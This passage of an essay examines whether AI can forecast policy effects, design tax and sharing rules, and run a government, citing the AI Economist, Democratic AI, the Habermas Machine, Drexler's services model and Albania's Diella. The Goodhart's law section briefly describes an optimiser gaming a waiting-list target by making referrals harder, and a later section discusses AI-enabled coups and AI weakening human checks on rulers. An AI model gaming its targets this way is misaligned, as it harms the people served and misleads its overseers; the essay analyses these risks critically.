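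*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) avoided most of this problem by using results released after the models' training data ended. The models read researchers' published plans for their experiments and forecast the effects. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, that is about 5 points. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

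The errors were small partly because the effects were small, so always predicting zero would also have been fairly close in many cases. Still, Astra's average squared error was only about half that of predicting zero. The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably good, which would help a government decide when to pay for a real trial.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found much weaker performance with older and smaller models. They simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 interventions to encourage action on climate change. The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as two simple regression models trained on real answers. But the language models' errors in estimating the interventions' effects were twice as large, at around 9 percentage points compared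 with just over 4.

One problem was that the simulated people acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in one model's simulations, and some ways of prompting the model raised it to 0.75. A government that relied on these simulations could easily conclude that a campaign had changed people's behaviour when it had only changed their beliefs.

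### Rules that nobody has tried

A water company can forecast tomorrow's demand from the temperature, the day of the week and past meter readings. The company doesn't need to know why people use more water on hot Saturdays, because the habits that produced the old readings will produce the next ones. Most predictions under existing rules don't require such an explanation either, and a narrow system can make them well if it has enough data.

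Now suppose the city limits water use to 180 litres a day for each registered resident. All the old readings come from a time without a limit. Some households will fill their baths the night before the limit takes effect. Others will shower at work, or register a lodger who does not exist to raise their allowance. Old patterns can break when a policy changes, a general problem that economists know as the Lucas critique.

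Predicting these reactions requires broad knowledge because the relevant facts lie outside the subject of the rule. Whether a household can invent a lodger depends on how the city registers residents, and whether people can shower at work depends on what employers provide. An engineer could add both possibilities to a water program, but only after thinking of them. In Vivalt's test, the models had to read a description of an intervention and draw on what they had learned about similar situations. A regression fitted to meter readings cannot take such a description as input.

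Some new rules are close to ones a city has already tried. If the city has raised the price of water by 5% and by 15%, a narrow program can probably estimate the effect of a 10% increase. The city can also try a new rule in one district first, and a narrow program may then be able to use the readings from that district to predict what would happen in similar ones. Likewise, in Li and Ji's study, the regressions did better than the language models when the regressions had real answers to learn from.

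Like the experiments on social media feeds, a trial in one district can miss effects that appear only when a change reaches everyone. A citywide limit might make it profitable to sell water from private wells, or the heaviest users might organise and vote out the council. Most of the studies in Vivalt's sample were randomised trials, which often have the same weakness, so a model that forecasts their results accurately may still be wrong about the effects of adopting a policy across a whole country.

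## Choosing rules and policies

A city that can roughly predict how residents will respond to a water limit can compare many limits and choose the best one. This work looks well suited to an optimiser, a program that searches a range of options for the one with the highest score. Somebody first has to give the optimiser the options, a goal to score them by, and a model that links each option to its results.

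### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a program to set income tax in a simulated economy whose workers were also programs. The workers moved around a grid, gathering wood and stone, trading them for coins and using them to build houses, which earned more coins. Some earned far more per house because they had more building skill. Each worker tried to maximise its utility:

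$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L$$

C is the number of coins the worker has, L is its total labour, and η is a positive number that controls how quickly extra coins lose their value to the worker. A tax makes the next house less rewarding, so a worker may decide not to build it.

A second program, the planner, set a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years. The simulation divided the revenue equally among the workers. The planner could observe trades but not skill. In one version of the experiment, its score was equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins the workers earn. If an economy has a productivity of 100 and an equality of 0.5, it scores 50. A tax that cuts productivity to 80 but raises equality to 0.7 gives a higher score of 56. In another version, the planner maximised the workers' average utility, with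 more weight on those who earned less.

Training is difficult because each change in tax rates changes what the workers should do, which in turn changes the best tax rates. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this in stages:

1. The workers practised while the researchers gradually introduced the costs of labour and then taxes. If the workers had faced the full costs from the start, their early mistakes might have taught them not to work at all.
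2. The planner set almost random taxes, so that the workers learned to respond to many different rates.
3. The planner began to favour rates that raised its score, while the workers continued to adapt.

The researchers compared the result with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. In a simple case, the formula gives the tax rate on top incomes that raises the most revenue:

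$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + a e}$$

Here *a* is larger when very high incomes are rarer. The elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which people's income falls when the share they keep after tax falls by 1%. If *a* is 2, the top rate is 67% when the elasticity is 0.25 and 33% when it is 1.

In a basic economy where 100 workers each decided once how long to work, the planner set almost the same taxes as the Saez formula. In the house-building economy with four workers, it beat the formula by over 12% on equality times productivity and by over 8% on weighted utility. With ten workers, it led by 8.6% and just over 2%, respectively.

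The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that each person responds to tax independently. In the simulation, when the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers lost income even though they weren't paying the higher rate. A standard statistical estimate from the simulation's records put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3.

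Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) had tried an earlier version on people, who played the game online for money. In simulation, that version beat the Saez formula by 16% on the trade-off between equality and productivity. With people, it only roughly matched the formula on that measure, although it did better on weighted welfare. Matching the formula was still a respectable result, because the researchers had not adjusted the tax for human players. The 2021 paper describes its results as not ready for real-world policy.

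### Redistribution by vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used people's votes as the score. In their game, four players received coins each round, which they could keep or invest in a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined how to share it out. Under equal sharing, each invested coin returns 0.4 coins to every player. The group gains 0.6 coins, but the investor loses 0.6, so everyone is tempted to let the others invest. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four received 10.

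The researchers recorded how people played and trained neural networks to play like them. They then trained a planner to design a rule that these virtual players would vote for. Finally, real people played under both the planner's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last paid round.

| Rival rule | How it shared the fund | Votes for the planner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
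| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player invested | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player invested | 54.5% |
| Designed for "rational" players | Mainly to the poorer players, if starting amounts differed | 57.2% |
| Human referees | As each referee decided | 63.3% |

The referees had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote. The planner's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but players who invested less than about half their coins got almost nothing back. When inequality was greatest, the planner did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian rule.

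The "rational" rule came from a planner trained on virtual players that maximised only their own returns, much like the workers in the AI Economist. It neglected the richest player, who soon stopped investing, which left the poorer players worse off too. When everyone started with the same amount, the rational rule did as well as the one based on human data. So a planner that optimises perfectly can still fail if its assumptions about people are wrong.

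### Sharing a common pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner on a resource that could run out. The planner divided a pool of up to 200 units among four players, who each kept some of their share and returned the rest. Whatever they returned grew by 40%. The planner's score was the total the players kept over the game.

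When every player got an equal share, people returned too little and the pool usually ran out. When shares were proportional to what players had returned in the previous round, anyone who returned nothing even once got nothing afterwards, and so had nothing to return. No game under that rule ended with all four players still taking part. The trained planner typically excluded such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Players kept about 150% more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, and the outcome was more equal.

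The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner:

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

Player *i* receives *eᵢ*, R is the size of the pool, and *cᵢ* is the amount that player returned in the previous round. When the pool is full, w is 1 and every player receives the same amount. When the pool holds 180 units, w is only about 0.1, so about 90% of the allocation depends on what players returned.

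This rule produced about as much for the players as the first trained planner. A retrained planner later produced more, but the simple rule gave more equal results, and players preferred it. They found it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may partly explain this preference, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only the trained planner's objective. Still, players evidently cared about more than the amount they took home, which the planner had maximised.

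Both Koster experiments used a single group of players with one fund or pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to a network of overlapping local pools. Its planner decides only how to redistribute what each pool produces, while simulated individuals change their strategies according to their payoffs.

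### The Habermas Machine

A policy can also begin as a statement that a group is willing to endorse. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts such statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. People in a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting formula picks the winner from those predicted rankings. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to write a new set of statements.

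The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements.

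The simulated election contributed most to the statements' success. A fairly small, old language model trained on people's rankings predicted those rankings better than a much larger model without that training. The specialised model was therefore better at this part of the work, although it had started as a general language model and drafting the statements required broad knowledge of language.

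The machine leaves much of the political work to people. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it does not inform participants about the issue, and that people still have to oversee the process and interpret the results. Tessler and colleagues describe its statements as proposals, not binding policy. They also warn that participants might misstate their views to influence the result, and that nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. A statement that 1,000 people can endorse might also be too bland to guide a decision.

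*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, in which people reason freely with each other. For example, a town might learn more from a clear account of why its residents disagree about a new road than from a statement most of them can accept.

### Language models as tax planners

Language models may reduce the engineering needed to build a policy simulation. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates people whose incomes and backgrounds follow US census statistics. A language model proposes tax rates, reads how the population responded and revises them, without any change to its parameters. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model as a tax planner and claims to increase equality without much loss of productivity.

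These systems are built on general models but perform a narrow task, because researchers still choose taxation as the subject and tax rates as the options. Researchers no longer have to write a formula for each person's preferences, but the simulated people's reactions then depend on what the language model learned from its training data. The experiments on predicting human behaviour showed that such simulations can be realistic in many respects and still mispredict the effect of an intervention.

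The earlier systems depended on people in similar ways:

| System | Goal | Options | Model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Equality times productivity, or weighted utility | Tax rates in fixed brackets | A game with self-interested workers |
| Democratic AI | Votes | Ways of sharing a fund | Virtual players that imitate people |
| Common-pool planner | Total amount players keep | Ways of dividing a pool | Virtual players that imitate people |
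| Habermas Machine | Endorsement by the group | Statements on a given question | A model trained on people's rankings |

Given these things, a narrow optimiser can choose rules, and sometimes better ones than people choose. It is harder to establish whether those rules still work outside the model.

### The Lucas critique

Suppose a country has 100 billion of taxable income and taxes it at 20%, which raises 20 billion. If the government raises the rate to 30% and nobody reacts, it collects 30 billion. If people work less, hide income or move abroad, and taxable income shrinks to 80 billion, it collects only 24 billion, so the increase brings in 4 billion instead of 10. If taxable income fell below about 67 billion, the government would collect less than it did at 20%.

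The 180-litre water limit raised the same problem, because records from before a new rule may not show how people will behave under it. The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He wanted economists to model what would stay the same under a new rule, such as people's preferences, and use that to predict how people would behave.

Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist does not have this problem, because its workers adapt to every tax the planner tries. The workers did learn to avoid tax. Under a schedule that taxes income between 50 and 100 coins at 50% and all other income at nothing, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years would pay 25 a year, or 50 in total, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second would pay only 25. The simulated high earners shifted income between years in much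 this way, and the planner's taxes still scored well.

But the workers could respond only with moves the game allowed, so they couldn't emigrate, bribe an inspector or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on people responding only in ways it models. The claim to escape the Lucas critique has therefore been shown to hold only inside the game.

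The common-pool experiments provide some evidence on the other side. The virtual players accurately predicted how people would behave under the simple rule, although their training data contained no games played under it. In another experiment, groups played three games in a row, and the retrained planner's results improved as people became familiar with it, so people had not quickly learned to exploit it. However, the simple rule combined equal and proportional sharing, both of which the virtual players had already encountered, and the possible moves stayed the same. People have much more time and many more ways to respond to a real policy.

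### Goodhart's law

A policy can also fail because the score stops reflecting the goal, as clicks on a feed do once people treat them as a target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control.

A 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a social technology describes how senior Chinese officials rewarded provincial leaders for economic growth, and how the leaders found ways to improve the figures. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on those numbers, and more than 30 million people starved. If senior officials now asked a language model to assess their subordinates, the subordinates could fill its source documents with flattering reports.

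An optimiser can make this worse because it searches thoroughly. An official who wants shorter hospital waiting lists might never think of making the referral form harder to complete. A program that tests thousands of changes could easily find that this shortens the list, while having no information about the patients who gave up. A health service can reduce the risk by using several measures, checking directly on some patients, and changing the target when people begin to game it. But somebody has to notice the gaming first, and the data the optimiser uses often doesn't include the evidence.

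### Hayek and Scott on planning

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could not run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A farmer knows which field floods, and a shopkeeper knows which customers pay late. Some of this knowledge goes out of date before anyone can report it. Some is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully put it into words. Prices let people act on what others know without learning the details. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they have never heard of the mine.

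This argument is much stronger against a planner that allocates every good than against one that sets a general rule. The AI Economist's planner chose tax rates and left the workers to decide what to gather and build. Similarly, a city that raises the price of water needs only a good estimate of how much less water households will use in total.

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, examines what happens when states act on a simplified picture of society. It opens with German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had destroyed the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil fertile. Scott found the same pattern in Soviet collective farms and in Tanzania in the 1970s, where officials moved millions of people into planned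 villages with little regard for what farmers knew about the land.

Scott blamed the worst schemes on a combination of simplification, planners' great confidence in their own designs, a state willing to use force and a population too weak to resist. An optimiser's model also simplifies, but it is likely to do less harm if a city can try the optimiser's advice in one district and residents can make the council drop it.

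### Whether AI weakens Hayek's argument

The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had defended socialist planning against Hayek, thought computers had settled the matter. In a 1967 essay, he wrote that a computer could solve an economy's equations in under a second. A newer version of this argument involves AGI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Bullock and colleagues (2025) suggest that a single vast AGI system could overcome the limits on attention and reasoning that the political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon saw in human organisations. They accept that such a state might be harder to understand and leave people less free.

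These replies mostly address calculation, whereas Hayek's main concern was knowledge. AI also helps with some of the knowledge problem. Language models have learned much practical advice from written text, and meters and phones record choices that no official could have tracked in 1945. But a model can't learn what nobody has recorded, and people often don't know what they would give up until they face a higher price. Political control can make the records worse. The essay cites Yang's 2026 argument that authoritarian states suppress the open dissent they would need as data to predict unrest. AI therefore weakens Hayek's argument most for activities that leave good records and change slowly, such as water use, and much less for new products or hidden grievances.

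*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the pursuit of autonomous general intelligence concentrates decisions in a few hands and repeats the failures of earlier centralised systems. According to the paper, Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which then had about 150 staff, was roughly as large per employee as total Soviet investment in 1975 was per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency. This comparison shows how few people control large investments, but it is not evidence that AI would plan as badly as Gosplan did.

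### Markets, bureaucracies and models

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats markets, bureaucracies and AI models as different technologies for processing information about society. Each reduces a complicated world to a summary that people can act on. The price of tin compresses everything that affects its supply into one number, a census puts people into categories, and a language model condenses a huge amount of text into statistical patterns. All of them lose information, so it is useful to compare what each one leaves out and who suffers as a result.

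A useful summary can favour one side, as grain grading did in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to campaign against what looked like a technical standard.

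Developers usually train AI models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. A model may therefore make poor decisions about people with unusual circumstances, and may give no sign that those decisions are unreliable. Officials also make mistakes with unusual cases, but they can ask a colleague or adjust how they apply a rule. The essay argues that much of a bureaucracy's coordination consists of such adjustments between people, and that a program that only carries out orders from the top would miss them.

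### Who decides what matters

Optimisation cannot determine how much one goal is worth in terms of another. The essay quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off." During the Depression, for example, the US agency that employed people on public works had to choose between projects that would stimulate the economy and projects that would help the unemployed immediately. It could estimate each project's effects, but those estimates could not determine how much future growth would justify leaving someone without work that winter.

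Tessler and colleagues give the example of the US system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics objected that it might discriminate against older people. After public consultations with patients and doctors, a new formula weighed ten variables. The process took 20 years.

A much simpler formula could add a patient's expected extra years of life to a multiple of the years they have waited. Suppose one patient would gain 20 years and has waited 1, while another would gain 8 and has waited 6. If each year of waiting counts once, their scores are 21 and 14, and the first patient gets the kidney. If it counts three times, the scores are 23 and 26, and the second patient gets it. A very narrow program can apply either weight perfectly, and better medical predictions would not show which one is right.

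After people say what they want, someone must still choose how to combine their answers. Suppose three people rate one proposal 9, 9 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the least satisfied person. An early version of the Habermas Machine could use either principle, but its designers had to choose which. Democratic AI used majority voting, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that this could let a majority ignore a minority. They say that their results do not support "AI government" and that elected representatives should remain responsible for putting policies into practice.

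A machine might become better than any politician at predicting which compromise people would accept. That would be valuable, but it would not oblige the losing side to comply. Players in the investment game had agreed to take part and risked only a small bonus, whereas taxpayers cannot opt out of a tax they dislike. Governments need a recognised right to impose a decision on people who still think it is wrong, and those people need a way to challenge it.

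Parliaments can delegate some of this power. Many have given central banks an inflation target and let them set interest rates. A parliament could similarly give an optimiser a set of weights. It would still be responsible for the weights, and for changing them if voters objected or circumstances made the original goal a bad one.

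## Running a government as a whole

A parliament could put one program in charge of water limits, another in charge of hospitals and a third in charge of the police, and each might do its own job well, but somebody would still have to coordinate their decisions.

Suppose a drought and an epidemic hit the same city. The water program can supply the driest districts through standpipes in the street for 10 million or with tankers for 15 million, so it chooses standpipes. But the queues at the standpipes spread the disease, and the extra infections cost the hospitals 12 million. Standpipes therefore cost 22 million, and tankers would have been cheaper. Then the tanker drivers go on strike, and only a pay settlement worth 9 million will end it. Tankers now cost 24 million, so standpipes are cheaper again.

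Engineers can build these connections into the programs if they know about them in advance, but there are many possible connections. Twenty kinds of crisis can combine in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and most cities have never experienced most of those combinations. The programs also draw on the same money, staff and public patience. Residents who have put up with a curfew for two months may ignore a hosepipe ban they would otherwise have obeyed, and records of earlier droughts won't show this.

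### Two ways to build a capable system

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes two approaches to building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers build or train a system for each job separately, much as engineers had to design a different device for each use of electricity. Programs that play Go or StarCraft are examples. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns skills on some tasks and applies them to very different ones with little or no further training. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, learned to predict the next word of a text and then did well on language tasks that its developers had not trained it for. People also generalise. They can learn to audit a company fairly quickly because they draw on skills from evolution and childhood, even though neither trained them for auditing.

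Ngo sees the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the way we divide work into tasks is so arbitrary. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself and then faced opponents with different styles. We could call playing itself and playing those opponents one task or two, but either way the program did not have to generalise very far.

He expects task-based training to succeed wherever developers can collect plenty of data, perhaps well enough to automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. A chief executive's job is harder to train for. It includes setting the company's direction, choosing whom to hire and writing speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the industry, the company's culture, its rivals, the government and how all of these will change over decades. Developers can't simulate so much of the world accurately, and there have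 been too few chief executives to learn from directly.

There have been even fewer heads of government. If 195 countries had existed since 1945 and each had completed a term every four years, there would have been 3,900 terms by 2025. Training by trial and error often takes billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. A developer could get more examples by splitting each term into separate decisions, but the results of those decisions overlap. Whether a government was right to close schools during an epidemic may depend on what it did about exams a year later. The records also show only the results of the choice the leader made, not of the alternatives.

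In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, Ngo connected several common ideas of generality: handling a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a few examples, and acting coherently over weeks or months. A system with a narrow job can memorise rules of thumb, but these are much less useful when situations vary widely, examples are few or the work goes on for a long time. A head of government faces all of these difficulties.

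This is a strong argument about how developers are likely to build a governing machine, but it doesn't prove that a task-based one is impossible. Ngo accepts that developers might train one directly through an enormous research effort, with help from other specialised systems, but he thinks systems able to generalise will be capable of governing first.

### AI-complete problems

Computer scientists call a task "AI-complete" if it seems to require general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, a class of hard problems in mathematics. A fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would also give us a fast way to solve all the others. Likewise, solving one AI-complete problem would supposedly solve the rest of AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed a formal definition, under which people must be able to solve the problem and an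 efficient procedure must be able to convert any other AI problem into it.

The label has often proved wrong. Translation was a common example, for reasons the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had set out in 1960. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program has to work out that "pen" means a child's playpen, which seems to require knowing how big boxes and pens usually are. Similar examples exist for almost any subject, so good translation appeared to need knowledge of everything. Yet by the late 2010s millions of people were relying on programs that could only translate. Researchers also applied the label to computer vision and driving, but specialised systems now recognise objects in photographs and operate driverless taxis in several American cities.

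These predictions failed partly because a machine could be useful without being perfect. A tourist can manage with a translation that gets one sentence in fifty wrong. Developers also had huge numbers of examples, such as documents people had already translated, and systems could often use statistical patterns in those examples to perform tasks that people had thought required understanding.

Governing offers few examples to learn from, and a government's rare failures can matter more than years of routine success. Lists of AI-complete problems also often include dealing with unexpected circumstances in any real-world problem. The expert systems of the 1980s worked within a limited subject and failed when something happened that their rules didn't cover. Unlike translation, coping with the unexpected has no fixed form of input and output for a narrow system to learn. Past mistakes in calling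 tasks AI-complete are a good reason to doubt the label when someone applies it to a particular government task, but they are weaker evidence that a narrow system could run a whole government.

### Atreides on human limits

In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) argues that governments have become too complicated for people to run and that only AGI can cope with them. The US tariff schedule, for example, ran to 4,334 pages in 2022. Nobody can keep that much detail in mind, so officials simplify and fall back on their biases. Atreides thinks adding specialists doesn't solve the problem, because they lose information whenever they communicate, and problems develop in the gaps between their fields. He thinks narrow AI makes the problem worse, because it works from probabilities without understanding and adds more complexity. An AGI, he argues, could expand its own mental capacity,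 examine a whole system at once and share information with other AGIs without losing any.

The point about gaps is persuasive. In the city with the drought, the water program and the hospitals each had accurate information, but the mistake came from the connection between them.

His main historical example is less convincing. The 1922 agreement on the Colorado River promised American states more water than the river usually carries, and Atreides treats this as an absurdity caused by too much complexity. But Eric Kuhn, a former general manager of a Colorado water district, and the water-policy writer John Fleck argue in *Science Be Dammed* (2019) that lower estimates of the flow were available at the time, and that the politicians preferred the higher ones because they made a deal easier. More intelligence would not have helped, because the negotiators already had good reasons to ignore the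 lower estimates.

Atreides also defines AGI as having consciousness, emotions and free will as well as a wide range of abilities. He counts anything without them as a narrow tool, however many tasks it can do, so a machine that ran every ministry well would still be narrow if it had no feelings. His claim that narrow AI can't fix government is therefore largely a claim about minds, like Searle's. He gives little evidence that broad competence without consciousness would not be enough.

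He mostly proposes AGI as an adviser that would analyse policy and leave governing decisions to people. His own laboratory was preparing such systems when he wrote the paper, so he had a stake in the conclusion. The argument also has a difficulty, because if governments are already too complex for any one person to understand, then a state can function, however badly, without a single mind that understands all of it. Human governments do this by dividing the work among departments, and a collection of machines might be able to do the same.

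### Assembling narrow services

Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of services takes the place of a single agent that can do everything. Each service does a fairly limited job, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services when nothing suitable exists.

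Drexler points out that human organisations already divide up knowledge and work to achieve things no individual could. A chemical company's accountants don't need to know organic chemistry. The managers who coordinate accountants and chemists need some knowledge of both subjects, but much less than the specialists have. He finds the same pattern inside AI systems. One translation program from 2017 contained thousands of small networks and a component that chose a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the networks specialised in different features of language without anyone assigning those roles.

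The collection needs a way to match each task to a service. Drexler suggests representing both as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that similar tasks and services have similar lists. A program can then compare the directions of two vectors, **t** for the task and **s** for a service, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert}$$

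A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for how much a task involves water and one for how much it involves medicine. Supplying dialysis patients during a drought might be (0.8, 0.6). A water-rationing service at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.80 to that task, and a hospital-supply service at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96, so the hospital-supply service gets the job. Real systems use many more numbers per vector, and according to Drexler they could already search more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

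If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower one that can train a new specialist for that kind of task. If that fails, it goes to services that do AI research. The collection can therefore keep expanding into areas its builders did not plan for. Drexler concludes that such an integrated and extensible collection would itself be general AI, without being a single agent.

His proposal supports the view that a state could run on narrow parts, but he does not claim that the whole would be narrow. That depends mostly on whether it includes services that create other services. A city with 50 fixed programs and no way to make another needs engineers whenever something new happens. If the collection can build the fifty-first program by itself, it no longer fits Goertzel's test for narrowness, because people don't have to rework it.

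A new service still takes time and data to create. If infections double every three days and a suitable service takes 30 days to develop, there will be about a thousand times as many infections by the time it is ready. Training data on a new disease would also be scarce at first, when the government most needed advice. In the interview with Filan, Ngo also said he expects one system to be much more efficient than many that have to cooperate, because developers can adjust all its parts in response to the overall result, so the parts learn to work together.

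Developments since 2019 have mostly favoured Ngo's view, because companies now build many different services on the same general language models. But a general system can still create narrow services of the kind Drexler described for its own use, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote separate programs to navigate a maze and predict guards' movements. In a government that worked this way, narrow programs could do most of the routine work while a general model coordinated them.

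Drexler expects people, not AI, to make the highest-level decisions. Missile defence and financial trading may require faster reactions than people have, but national strategy depends more on the quality of decisions than on their speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can instead give people a set of excellent options, and leaders can approve plans in advance so that the response is quick. He expects surprises that demand an immediate, large-scale and unplanned change of strategy to be rare. He may be right, since even a fast epidemic gives a cabinet days or weeks to act. But his model of government still relies on people to choose the goals and to respond to much of what nobody foresaw.

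### A few people with powerful tools

A government that relies on people for breadth may not need many of them. In the early twentieth century, the Indian Civil Service had about a thousand senior officials in a country of roughly 300 million people. They relied on a far larger number of Indian clerks, police officers and soldiers to collect taxes and enforce decisions. Narrow AI could do much of this subordinate work, which would let a small group control a large population without a general system.

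In 2002, the political scientists Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described an early version of this change in the handling of Dutch student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials met applicants and used their own judgement. Later they filled in forms on a screen, and eventually software decided most cases by itself. Judgement moved to the much smaller number of people who designed the software and translated the law into rules.

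Bullock, Hammond and Krier take up this development in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) and consider how AI could change state capacity, meaning a state's ability to carry out its decisions. They fear that a state could use AI to watch and control people so effectively that society can no longer restrain it. They also fear the opposite, that private groups with powerful AI could become so capable that the state loses its authority. They recommend institutions that combine machines with meaningful human oversight. They are writing about AGI, but narrower systems, such as the facial-recognition software that Chinese police departments bought, could provide much of the capacity they describe.

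A small elite could still have too few people to make the decisions its programs can't. Suppose a state makes 100 million decisions a year and its programs settle 99% of them. The other million need a person, and if each takes an hour, 500 officials working 2,000 hours a year can handle them. In a crisis, many more cases fall outside what the programs were built for. If the share they can't settle rises to 10%, the state needs 5,000 officials. The arrangement then fails during the crisis, when good government matters most, unless the elite can recruit quickly or has a broader system to help.

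The elite would also no longer face a kind of resistance that often protects the public. A ruler who orders an army to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need their cooperation. Replacing an entire army would take very capable machines. But a program that stops opponents' benefit payments or flags their cars could be very simple, and it would replace officials who might have refused to do so.

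In this arrangement, people govern and narrow AI extends their reach. It is the most plausible way for narrow systems to transform government, because it requires little beyond existing technology. It also depends on people continuing to govern. In his interview with Filan, Ngo said that the best outcome would combine human and machine intelligence, but he expected machines to do more and more of the thinking. He thought governments or regulators would have to decide to limit this, because engineers couldn't simply build the limit into the machines.

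### Diella and other delegations

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, added an AI system called Diella to his cabinet. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Albania's information-society agency developed it with Microsoft, using a general language model from OpenAI. Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption.

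A decree made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister, so a person holds the legal authority behind it. Reuters reported that the government gave no details about human oversight when it announced the appointment. In December 2025 a court put the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Software that scores bids fairly may reduce some kinds of corruption, but a person who controls the criteria or the software can still influence who wins.

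A forecasting question that asked only when an AI would become a minister might already be resolved, because Albania has given Diella that title. Diella's work is far more limited than the title suggests. Even if it decided every tender alone, it would be applying criteria to bids, which is administration. People would still choose whether Albania should build a road or a hospital.

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a part in writing laws. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services in one database. AI will use the database to track the effects of laws and suggest changes, and officials expect this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The government also announced that a National AI System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. An adviser can have a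 lot of influence, especially if ministers don't have time to check its work, but the country's rulers and ministers still approve the laws.

An AI system's influence can exceed its formal authority. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged without telling his colleagues where it came from, and they passed it unanimously. ChatGPT wrote the entire law, but Rosário identified the problem and chose the solution, and the council gave the text legal force.

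These delegations provide little evidence about whether AI can govern, because in each case people set the goals and kept the final decision. They do show that institutions are willing to hand over work to AI before anyone has established how well it does that work.

### Models running shops

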